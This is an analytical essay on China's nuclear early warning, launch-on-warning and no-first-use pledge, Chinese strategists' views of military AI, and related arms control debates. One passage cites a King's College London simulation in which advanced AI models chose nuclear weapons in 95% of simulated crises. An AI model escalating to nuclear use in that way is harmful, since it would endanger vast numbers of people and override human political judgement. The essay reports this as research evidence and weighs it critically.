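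If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the sensitive system would be about 99% likely to be real, provided that false alarms stayed as rare as before. But false alarms would probably become more common. In a war over Taiwan, the sensors would face conventional missile launches, jamming and possibly cyberattacks. If these produced a false alarm on one day in 100, the chance that an alarm was real would fall back to 9%.

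Real warning systems have also been noisier than this invented one. The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack in early warning systems from 1977 through 1984, about seven a day. Operators dismissed almost all of them long before a president heard about them, so they are not equivalent to the alarms in the example. They do show how much filtering people once did, and a military might now want AI to do that filtering.

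It would be very hard to prove that the AI was reliable enough. A system would have to run for centuries before anyone could measure a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 days. Engineers can test it on simulated attacks and recorded noise, but the dangerous false alarm is likely to come from something they did not think to simulate.

### Two witnesses or one verdict

The traditional remedy is to require two different kinds of sensor to agree, which the US military calls dual phenomenology. A satellite detects the heat of a launch, a radar separately detects the missile, and an attack counts as confirmed only if both detect it. In the invented example, suppose an alarm from the sensitive system has a 9% chance of being real. If an independent radar detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, its confirmation raises that chance to about 99%.

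Checking a satellite warning against radar works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Richter and Tom find that Chinese researchers are more interested in fusion, which means combining data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into a single judgement. One study they cite, by researchers linked to a PLA missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, aimed to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. But an officer who receives only the combined result may be unable to tell whether the radar detected anything, or whether the software gave the satellite data so much weight that it discounted an empty radar screen.

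Richter and Tom infer that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology rule. Their evidence, mainly what Chinese authors discuss in open journals and what they leave out, is too weak for that conclusion. China has both satellite and radar sensors, and it would keep a rule for authorizing nuclear launches secret. Richter and Tom concede that high confidence is impossible. A fused system could also preserve the safeguard, with little delay, if it displayed the satellite and radar assessments separately beside the combined one. China could usefully confirm this publicly without revealing where its radars are or how well they work.

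### Whether launching on warning would keep the pledge

In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the authors at the PLA's Academy of Military Science claim that launching before impact is compatible with no first use. Kulacki (2015), in *The Chinese Military Updates China’s Nuclear Strategy*, translates the passage. China could retaliate after confirming that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles at it, but "before the enemy nuclear warheads have reached their targets and effectively exploded". They add that this would be "in accord with our guiding policy of no first use". Set out step by step, the argument seems to be:

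1. The pledge forbids China to use nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them.
2. An enemy uses nuclear weapons when it launches them, and not only when they explode.
3. China would launch only after confirming that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles at it.
4. So the enemy would already have used nuclear weapons, and China would be retaliating.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The authors take the second premise for granted, but it agrees with common sense. Someone who shoots back while a bullet is in the air has not fired first, and a ballistic missile, like a bullet, normally cannot be called back. The authors also argue that launching early would save China's missiles from destruction, which is a reason to want the option but is irrelevant to whether it fits the pledge.

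The third premise is the weak one because it assumes that a "confirmed" attack is a real one. If the warning is false, China's "retaliation" is the first use of nuclear weapons in the war. Its leaders might sincerely believe that they had kept the pledge, but the pledge makes no exception for honest mistakes. Kulacki notes that the text does not explain how the PLA would confirm an attack or discuss false or ambiguous warnings. This is a serious gap because the passage's whole argument rests on confirmation.

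Other Chinese military authors have taken the danger more seriously. A writer in *PLA Daily* in 2021 used two false alarms, from 1980 and 1983, to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. In the 1983 case, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false partly because he expected a first strike to involve many more missiles, which the warning system did not take into account. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as an indirect criticism of China's own posture. As they present it, the two writers' objection is that high readiness and automation are dangerous. Neither writer argues that launch on warning would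 break the pledge.

An early-warning system can also detect a missile correctly while its operators mistake the type of warhead it carries. James Acton argued in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment that such a mistake, made while the missile was in flight, could cause escalation only in a conflict involving the United States or Russia, since only they could respond with nuclear weapons before it landed. China will also be able to do so if it completes its own system. In 2022, a Chinese expert complained in the *Global Times* that it is virtually impossible to tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight has a nuclear warhead, and that this could push countries to consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. He was criticizing American weapons, but the same uncertainty undermines the claim that China would launch only after confirming a nuclear attack.

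Some attacks are easier to identify as nuclear than others. American intercontinental missiles carry only nuclear warheads, so a track that begins at a missile base in Montana would be strong evidence of a nuclear attack. Kristensen and colleagues add that China's new silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Richter and Tom think that China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly for air defence, which would keep the most ambiguous weapons out of the launch decision. The hardest case would be a ballistic or hypersonic missile fired from the western Pacific during a conventional war. AI could compare its launch point, speed and path with those of known types, but if the same missile could carry either kind of warhead, more processing could not determine which one it carried, because the sensors would not have recorded that.

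According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have at times said in private that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces could justify a nuclear reply. The 2013 textbook takes the opposite position, that China's nuclear weapons are not for deterring conventional attacks. Under the view expressed in private, mistaking a conventional attack for a nuclear one would matter less, since China might respond to both in the same way. But a nuclear reply to a conventional attack would contradict the plain meaning of China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances".

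The second premise also depends on what "use" means. On a strict reading, a nuclear weapon has not been used until it explodes, so China would be acting before anyone had used one. A defender of the argument could reply that the enemy's warheads would still explode first because they were launched first, which is likely but not certain. Suppose American intercontinental missiles were 30 minutes from China, and China responded eight minutes later by launching a DF-26 at Guam. The DF-26 might fly for less than 20 minutes, so its warhead could explode first. The enemy's warheads might also fail, in which case China's would be the only nuclear explosions of the war.

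Official texts slightly favor the strict reading but do not require it. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office commits China to "striking only after being attacked", and in its April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the government promises a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". "Suffers" better describes an attack that has landed than one still on its way. But neither phrase defines when an attack begins, and neither document covers missiles in flight.

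Specialists have disagreed for years about whether launch on warning is consistent with the no-first-use pledge. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), by two US-based scholars of China's military, classes it as a first-use posture. The paper also found that Chinese strategists were debating whether it was desirable and whether it was consistent with the pledge. On the narrow question of what "first use" means, the Academy of Military Science argument is stronger, provided that the attack is real and nuclear. Most people would call a country that had fired hundreds of nuclear missiles the first user, even if none had landed yet. But China's leaders would have to know within minutes that the attack was real and nuclear, and the argument does not explain how they could.

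The academy's reading could also appeal to both supporters and critics of the no-first-use pledge. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired PLA major general who supports the pledge, reports that its Chinese critics think it would leave China "in a very passive position" in a conflict over Taiwan, and that some people in the PLA agree. He believes only a minority want to abandon the pledge, and he warns that doing so would draw China into a costly arms race. Launching before impact offers the critics a faster and less vulnerable force without requiring the government to withdraw a promise it has repeated since 1964.

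China would not have to launch on warning even if it could. Cheng notes that China could copy the American arrangement, which requires confirmation from more than one kind of sensor and lets the leader wait until after the enemy's warheads explode. It could also respond to a warning by sending mobile launchers out of their bases, moving its leaders to shelter and preparing the silo missiles without firing them. If the alarm proved false, the launchers could return to base. An alarm from a sensitive AI detector would be a much better reason to take these measures than to launch, although an adversary that saw the launchers moving might raise its own alert level.

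## Whether AI makes nuclear war more likely: the views of Chinese strategists

Chinese writers on AI and nuclear weapons often worry that American AI could find China's missiles, allowing American weapons to destroy them before China has fired any. Some of them think AI could also make war less likely by giving leaders better information. Nearly all of these writers are academics, and none can commit the government to a policy.

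### Stability as the weaker side sees it

American specialists usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, when neither side would gain by striking first, and arms-race stability, when neither would gain by building more weapons. The concept of strategic stability grew out of the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University, explains in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that the greatest danger then was what Thomas Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Either side might have struck only because it thought the other was about to.

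Chinese scholars also use the concepts of crisis stability and arms-race stability. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that American military AI harms crisis stability by encouraging pre-emptive nuclear strikes, and arms-race stability by starting a race in intelligent weapons that are opaque and hard to control. But Chinese scholars write from the weaker side, which has much more reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

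Chinese strategists think stability depends on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country accepts that the other could hit back after any attack. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing promotes no first use partly to get Washington to commit to mutual vulnerability (cited in Clarke, 2025). Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, complains that the United States has never formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China and has refused to promise to leave China's retaliatory forces alone.

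The Chinese government also uses the term more loosely. In the English version published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 2025 white paper lists American nuclear policy, missile defence and military AI among the threats to "global strategic stability". It also presents the modernization of China's nuclear forces as a way of safeguarding stability. There is a serious argument for this, since an enemy has less reason to strike first if enough Chinese missiles would survive to retaliate. But the argument doesn't apply to vulnerable weapons, such as missiles in fixed silos. If China must launch these within minutes or lose them, they put pressure on both sides in a crisis.

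### Finding the missiles, and stopping the rest

China's road-mobile missiles survive by hiding and moving. To destroy one, an attacker has to find the launcher, distinguish it from lorries and decoys, and track it until a weapon arrives. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres in the half hour a missile takes to arrive from the United States. AI could search far more satellite and radar images than people can and predict where the launcher would go next.

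Saalman summarizes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Chen and Zhu argue that AI can do harm just by making China's retaliation less believable, even if a disarming strike is not certain to succeed. The stronger side would then have a less risky way to attack, while the weaker side would fear losing its weapons if it waited. Leaders could end up choosing between attacking too early and losing the war. Chen and Zhu also expect the weaker side to build more dangerous weapons to compensate, and the resulting race to push countries into deploying unsafe AI.

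Yuan finds the same concern about China's sea-based missiles, which American forces might use AI to locate for conventional or nuclear strikes. The United States could face a similar threat. According to a study Yuan quotes, China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space and eventually aims to track American submarines around the world.

A good reply to all this is that a disarming strike has to destroy almost all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. If the United States had an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 50 launchers, its chance of destroying all 50 would be only about 8%. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance would be about 60%, and few presidents would start a nuclear war at those odds.

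AI's errors are often correlated. A program that detects one kind of camouflage will probably detect it everywhere, while a program fooled by it may miss every launcher. Neither American nor Chinese planners could therefore be sure whether the Americans would succeed. Chen and Zhu suggest that China could respond by hardening its silos, attacking the enemy's sensors, or using deception and AI-generated false data. They admit that such measures could deepen mistrust. Attacking sensors in a crisis would be especially dangerous because it could look like the start of a war.

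Missiles that survived a first strike would still have to get past American defences. Jiang argues that AI will help those defences tell warheads from decoys. In space, a light balloon can follow the same path as a warhead, so a defender who can't tell them apart may waste interceptors on balloons. Software that recognized small differences in how the objects move or cool would leave more interceptors for the warheads.

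Better tracking and better interception multiply each other's effects. If China has *N* warheads that can reach the United States, an attack destroys a share *s* of them, and defences stop a share *d* of the rest, the number that arrive is *N*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*). These figures are invented:

| Case | Warheads | Destroyed before launch | Intercepted | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
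| AI improves tracking | 200 | 95% | 50% | 5 |
| AI also improves interception | 200 | 95% | 75% | 2 or 3 |
| China builds more warheads | 1,600 | 95% | 75% | 20 |

In this example, China would need eight times as many warheads to get back to where it started. Ding and Jiang fear an arms race driven by this logic. They want China to promote global rules for military AI, but they also want it to greatly improve its intelligentized forces, which would contribute to such a race.

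The jump in interception may never happen, because developers would need data on how Chinese warheads and decoys behave in flight, and China could change its decoys. Deterrence also does not fall in proportion to the number of warheads that arrive, since two or three nuclear explosions in American cities would still be a catastrophe. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) accepts that classic deterrence will keep working as long as a country can reliably strike back, so the disagreement is about whether AI will take that ability away from China.

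### Cyberattack and shared networks

For years the United States has pursued what it calls "left of launch", which means disabling enemy missiles before they fire, for instance by cutting off their command systems with cyber or electronic attacks. An attacker who can block the launch order does not need to find the missile. Jiang lists left of launch among Chinese worries, along with the American practice of operating inside other countries' networks. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence of American attacks since 2022 on the National Time Service Center, which keeps the official time for China. Communications and navigation systems depend on precise timing.

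AI could help an attacker work faster and on a larger scale, and the data a defender's AI relies on would be another target. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) argue in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. A threat to retaliate is weaker if nobody can tell who attacked, and in a crisis Chinese leaders might assume the attacker was American.

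Still, a cyberattack is a poor basis for a nuclear first strike. The attacker can't rehearse it on the real system or be sure that it will work, and China has redundant communications links. Jiang himself thinks AI could make nuclear command more resilient. These points are less reassuring about accidental war, because officers who discover foreign software in a command network may be unable to tell whether someone put it there to spy or to cut communications before an attack.

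The danger grows if conventional and nuclear forces share a network. Yuan, who draws partly on a 2021 *PLA Daily* article by Xu Lin and two co-authors, lists this among the ways AI could unsettle the nuclear balance. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States might attack a Chinese relay station because it was guiding conventional missiles at American ships. Targeting software might have chosen the station as the point where one strike would do the most damage. If the station also carried nuclear warnings, Beijing would lose part of its warning system and might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

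China could reduce this risk by building separate networks, though it would have to pay for two. It could also tell Washington which stations to avoid, but an enemy could use that list to choose targets. Jiang wants the two governments to explore how to identify such sites and keep them safe. He also notes that armies can use commercial satellite networks such as Starlink in wartime, which makes it harder to distinguish civilian from military targets. These problems predate AI, but AI adds speed and the possibility that a program will recommend a target without any information about its nuclear role.

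### Faster crises and misread signals

Chinese authors also fear that AI will give leaders more information to interpret and less time to interpret it. Jiang describes officials who have too much information, some of it planted by an enemy, and too little time to sort the true from the false. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, warns that governments may increasingly mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. If an American drone flew into Chinese airspace because its software had failed, it would look the same to China as if an officer had sent it.

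As evidence that AI itself might escalate, Jiang cites a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But this evidence comes from simulations, and no government is known to have put a language model in charge of its nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also objects that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. This is a strong reply to the fear that a machine could start a war by itself, but a weaker one to Xiao and Jiang, who worry mainly about what humans will believe when they make that decision.

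Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no-first-use policies as a way to address the root cause of AI-related nuclear risk. A country that will never strike first can have a simpler command system, and its leaders have less reason to hurry. This argument is convincing if China waits for an attack to land before retaliating, but much less so under early warning counterstrike, in which it would launch before the attack lands.

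Mistaken beliefs about AI could be dangerous too. According to Jiang, some experts think AI favours the attacker so heavily that a surprise strike on the enemy's leaders could paralyse all retaliation, and that whoever waits will lose. A government that believed this might strike early even if it were false. Jiang therefore wants the two countries to discuss how each perceives the other's AI, as well as the systems themselves.

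### The case for benefits

Chen and Zhu, who describe the danger to mobile missiles, also think AI could calm a crisis. When nuclear-armed countries distrust each other and struggle to judge each other's intentions, better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. AI could also help inspectors supervise nuclear facilities and verify disarmament. Chen and Zhu believe technical measures, including ones that help missiles survive a first strike, can offset at least some of the damage AI does to stability.

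Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University takes both sides as well. In the 2022 article, Zhang expects AI to make early warning more reliable and human misjudgement less likely, and to strengthen arms control agreements by making checks on nuclear arsenals more efficient. Yet Yuan cites Zhang's work on the danger that neither side could predict the other's AI in a crisis. Jiang, who is similarly divided, thinks AI-powered sensors could increase transparency and help governments communicate.

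Many of the benefits and dangers come from the same equipment, so it would be misleading to sort these authors into optimists and pessimists. If the United States uses a program to confirm that China's launchers are in their garrisons, Washington may be reassured that no attack is coming, but it also knows where the launchers are. A country will therefore find it easier to welcome more transparency if it is already confident that its weapons would survive an attack.

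Some uses of AI do not make another country's missiles easier to destroy, such as finding faults in communications equipment or giving a Chinese officer a second opinion on a radar signal. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's benefits. He wants them to break down nuclear systems and possible crises into steps, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines that both can accept.

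### Wu Riqiang and the habit of secrecy

Such talks would require China to discuss things it has usually kept secret. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in *International Security*, Wu (2025) argues that classical arms control theory came out of the American and Soviet experience and does not describe China's. As the weaker party, China developed its own tradition, which puts building military capability ahead of reassuring rivals and relies on a high level of secrecy. Secrecy helps protect a small force, because an enemy that does not know how many missiles there are, or where they are, can't be sure of destroying them.

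Nuclear testing did much to shape this tradition. In 1963, the year before China's first test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring China into a treaty limiting tests. By Wu's count, China had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050 by the time China signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, and the ban preserved that difference. According to Wu, China came to see arms control as something the leading powers propose once they have what they need.

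Wu thinks that China, as its arsenal grows, should now learn from the Cold War and the war in Ukraine that nuclear powers share an interest in reducing risk. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will accept this until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. He wants Washington to help by showing restraint and accepting mutual vulnerability. Clarke suggests a more demanding condition, that China may consider serious arms control with the United States only after reaching at least parity.

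Wu's Lawfare summary of the article does not mention AI, but some predictions follow from it. China is likely to accept principles that require little of it and reveal nothing, and to avoid definitions that invite questions about its equipment. It will probably keep developing AI for warning and for getting past missile defences during negotiations. It is also likely to suspect that a freeze on military AI would lock in an American lead, much as the test ban did.

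The Lima statement and the abstention on Resolution 80/23 fit these predictions, but both have several possible causes. A better test will be whether China becomes more open as its arsenal grows. If secrecy comes from weakness, a larger and safer force should reduce the need for it. But if AI improves tracking as fast as China builds missiles, Chinese strategists may never feel secure enough to start the learning Wu hopes for.

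The tradition may not be fixed. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) rejects the claim that China is "just not interested" in arms control and finds some progress during the Obama years. In an earlier article on American and Soviet negotiations, *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定*, Wu himself expected that China would find it hard to stay out of arms control much longer.

Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. NIPP, a US research institute, has published an argument that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it tried to catch up in AI. This suspicion depends on China continuing to advance while others held back, whereas the Chinese one depends on China keeping the agreement and being stuck in second place. Verification would help with both, but inspectors cannot count AI software the way they count missiles.

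### What Jiang and Sisson propose

Chinese and American experts have discussed these problems unofficially since October 2019, in a dialogue run by CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams thought they needed parallel lists of definitions so that each would know exactly what the other meant.

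In September 2026 two participants, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of Brookings, set out proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne, Jiang wants explicit red lines: AI must not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare systems should also be protected. Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

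Neither of these rules would stop a president from ordering such an attack, which is a large part of what Chinese strategists fear about "left of launch". In his May 2026 paper, Jiang went further and suggested that the two countries explore a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems at all. Such a promise would address the fear more directly, but it would be much harder to monitor, since spies might need to enter the same networks.

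Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments do not use the same words for different levels of automation. Saalman notes that the United States already uses two terms, "human control" for nuclear decisions and "human judgement" for conventional force, and that the official English text of China's 2025 white paper introduces a third, "human primacy". A missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead could fall under both American standards.

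In May, Jiang said that the purpose of human control is to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorized decisions and so secure the national leadership's absolute control of nuclear weapons. On this view, a disobedient general is as much a problem as a faulty program. A definition of human control based on this purpose could satisfy Beijing without requiring anyone to check the program used to warn the leadership of an attack, a check that an American negotiator would probably want.

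In May he also suggested gradually banning nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms, starting with a promise not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. He wanted China to discuss the risks with Pakistan while the United States talked to India.

The proposed hotline would connect the two militaries when an AI system did something unexpected. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The first country could quickly call to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that officials were still investigating. The hotline would be more military than the AI incident channel that Xi and Trump agreed on later that month.

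China's record suggests that its officials might not communicate quickly enough in an AI incident, which might leave only minutes to respond. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, writing in War on the Rocks in January 2026, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. Officers low in the hierarchy have little freedom to act on their own.

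The line could still carry a message that did not need an immediate answer, such as a US report that one of its systems had malfunctioned. It would work much less well for a similar report from China, because a Chinese officer would need permission to admit the fault. The recipient of either report would also have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had attacked on purpose could claim an accident too. The countries would have to agree on procedures beforehand, and the Chinese leadership would have to let duty officers use them.

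Neither government has endorsed the proposals. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges the official talks by the modest standard of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and improve communication, because the talks include no verification or enforcement. The same standard suits most of what Jiang and Sisson want. Jiang wants the two countries to make AI and nuclear weapons a priority now, but Sun is more cautious and thinks they should deepen the principle they already share before rushing into substantive military talks.

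Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that an agreement reached now could remain useful for years even if AI changes quickly, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. This is probably truer of nuclear command than of most military systems, because governments have strong reasons to test changes there carefully. It is less true of the AI that outsiders might use to attack nuclear command systems.

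Saalman wrote in February 2026, according to AsiaOne, that human control over nuclear use was an important area of agreement between the two countries, even as both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. These are compatible because the Lima statement covers little beyond the final decision. SIPRI finds that governments generally agree on the principle of human control but not on how to define it or put it into practice. In her survey from the same month, Saalman suggests starting talks with specific functions of AI, such as guidance or situational awareness, that technical and media reports already describe. Chinese officials could discuss what those functions should be allowed to do without first confirming which of them the Rocket Force uses.

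## Arms control treaties and pledges: what binds China, and whether it reaches AI

No arms control treaty that China has joined limits the use of AI in nuclear command. The Lima statement on human control is very probably a political promise, which China could drop without breaking international law. But China has also made a binding promise never to use nuclear weapons against most of Latin America, Africa, Central Asia and the South Pacific. A nuclear strike there would break that promise even if a computer error caused the launch.

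### Who has to disarm first

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, they kept their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate on disarmament. China was one of the five but did not join the treaty until 1992.

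Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as quoted in a background paper for the *1995 Review and Extension Conference*, commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" for ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and for nuclear disarmament.

China accepts that Article VI applies to all five nuclear-weapon states but argues that those with the largest arsenals should make cuts first. In its April 2026 national report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs assigns these states a "special and primary responsibility". It says they should make deep, verifiable, irreversible and legally binding cuts, and the others should join "when conditions are ripe". The ministry considers it neither fair nor realistic to expect China to negotiate with the United States and Russia now.

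China has a good case that the United States and Russia bear a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. Their arsenals are still several times the size of China's, and the idea that the biggest nuclear powers have a special responsibility dates back at least to a 1978 General Assembly session on disarmament. But Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to "each of the Parties" and does not set an order. It also covers ending the arms race, and China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2019. The Arms Control Association finds that Beijing has used the "special and primary" formula to avoid serious arms control talks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. Shi Jiuyong of China was one of the judges.

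China's reading supports the demand that the United States and Russia cut first much better than it supports China's refusal to negotiate at all. Talks about transparency, or about AI in nuclear command, would not require China to give up any warheads. It could also be a very long time before China's conditions are met. They are further from being met than they were a year ago, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, expects Beijing to resist any framework that would cap its growing forces.

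The government answers that it has been offering a different commitment, no first use. In January 1994 it sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty in which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. It revived the idea in July 2024 in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), and would now accept a joint political statement instead of a treaty. According to China Daily's *Working paper on no-first-use of weapons policy*, the initiative presents no first use as "a practical step to implement Article VI".

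The other four have not taken up the offer. Alberque (2025), in a paper for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, calls it a non-starter and argues that wider adoption of no first use could make war more likely. American allies such as Japan and South Korea count on US nuclear weapons to deter even a conventional attack, and a no-first-use treaty would remove that protection. Alberque wants China to reduce its threats to its neighbours and disclose more about its arsenal.

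A treaty on mutual no first use could affect AI without mentioning it. Negotiators would need to settle whether a country "uses" nuclear weapons when it launches them or when they explode, which the Chinese pledge leaves open. A launch caused by a false warning would then breach the treaty as well as the pledge.

The proposal made some progress at the 2026 NPT review conference. *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), by the British disarmament group Salisbury CND, reports that the first draft of the outcome called on all nuclear-weapon states to declare no first use and to take "doctrinal and force posture measures to this effect". Such measures would have been awkward for China, which is building the silos and warning satellites it would need to launch its missiles before an incoming strike lands. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper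 on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) lists 25 points for the outcome. They include the treaty or political statement, but none would change how quickly forces can fire, and none concerns AI. The conference failed, so neither text has any legal effect.

### Australia's submarines and the purpose of the treaty

China relies on a different kind of argument when it objects to AUKUS, the 2021 partnership in which the United States and Britain are helping Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors run on highly enriched uranium of a grade that could also be used in bombs. The fullest statement of the Chinese case is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (2023). In outline:

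1. No nuclear-weapon state has ever before transferred naval reactors and weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons.
2. Article 14 of Australia's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets a country withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while a permitted military activity, such as submarine propulsion, is using it. Nobody has ever invoked this clause.
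3. The agency would learn the quantity and composition of the uranium but no military secrets, so it could not be sure that none had gone into a bomb.
4. Other countries could follow Australia's example and put large amounts of uranium beyond the inspectors' reach.
5. The deal therefore contravenes the NPT's "object and purpose", and the three governments should wait until all IAEA members have agreed on how to apply Article 14.

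The opposing reading starts from the wording of the NPT, which forbids Australia to acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, but not reactors. The treaty requires inspection of peaceful nuclear activities, and the standard IAEA agreement includes Article 14 because its drafters expected that some countries might want nuclear propulsion. The three governments plan to deliver the reactors as sealed units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. The IAEA's director general, whom the Chinese paper quotes, accepted in March 2023 that Australia needs an arrangement under Article 14 and that it must be effective.

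China is right that the precedent matters. A government less trusted than Australia's could use Article 14 as cover for a weapons programme, and specialists in many countries worry about this. Other parts of the case are weaker. The ministry argues that the IAEA would violate its own statute by furthering a military purpose, but by that reasoning Article 14 itself, which the agency's board approved decades ago, would violate the statute. The demand for consensus would give China a veto. The ministry names no article of the NPT that the deal would break, and a treaty's object and purpose help to interpret its words but do not normally add prohibitions.

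The objection is probably partly political. The US-South Korean plan for nuclear-powered submarines, announced in November 2025, raises the same basic question about inspecting submarine fuel, but China is not accusing South Korea of acting against the purpose of the treaty. In its April 2026 report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs only "hopes" that the two countries will "practice prudence." The tone may be milder because their plan is much less developed.

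### From nuclear energy to a right to technology

Article IV of the NPT recognizes an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. China has spent five years trying to get the UN to recognize something similar for technology in general, which now prominently includes AI.

China first submitted a resolution on "peaceful uses" in 2021. The General Assembly adopted it by 75 votes to 55, with the United States opposed. Huang's *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful transfers* describes it as Beijing's first arms control resolution and quotes an observer who called AUKUS "a typical non-peaceful military exchange". China evidently wanted to contrast the AUKUS military transfer with the civilian trade that Western export controls restrict.

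The Assembly adopted further versions in 2022 and 2024. Opposition remained large. In a 2024 committee vote on one paragraph, the United Nations recorded 87 in favour, 53 against and 22 abstentions. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that before submitting the fourth version in October 2026, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called the peaceful use of science and technology "an inalienable right of all countries under international law". The Assembly adopted this version on 4 December, Beijing time. Xinhua reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of AI widening the gap between rich and poor countries and condemned a "technological iron curtain" of export controls. According to a summary by Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, the resolution urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international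 obligations.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) argues that states have a right to peaceful technology because they have a right to development, not as a reward for obeying non-proliferation rules. The ministry accepts that governments may control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and objects only to "undue" restrictions. The United States says that export controls affect less than 1% of world trade, and the ministry replies that this 1% is the advanced equipment poor countries most need to catch up.

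The claim has a weak legal basis. Article IV covers only nuclear energy, and a General Assembly resolution cannot by itself create a right to buy advanced chips. Because 50 or more countries have voted against the resolution, it would also be hard to show that a general custom has developed.

A right to peaceful use would not cover a computer in a nuclear command post, which has no peaceful purpose. But it could still affect nuclear forces indirectly, because the same chips and models can diagnose cancer or analyse missile tracks. A country with free access to them for civilian purposes could also use them in its nuclear forces. The 2024 paper offers no way to check how a buyer intends to use them. China insists that inspectors must be able to track the uranium used for submarines, but nobody has yet worked out an equivalent inspection for AI.

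### A test ban that China signed and never ratified

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids its parties to carry out nuclear explosions of any size. It has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some of them, including China and the United States, have not. China has only signed the treaty, in September 1996, so the 2025 white paper from its State Council Information Office overstates China's commitment by listing it among the treaties that China "has joined".

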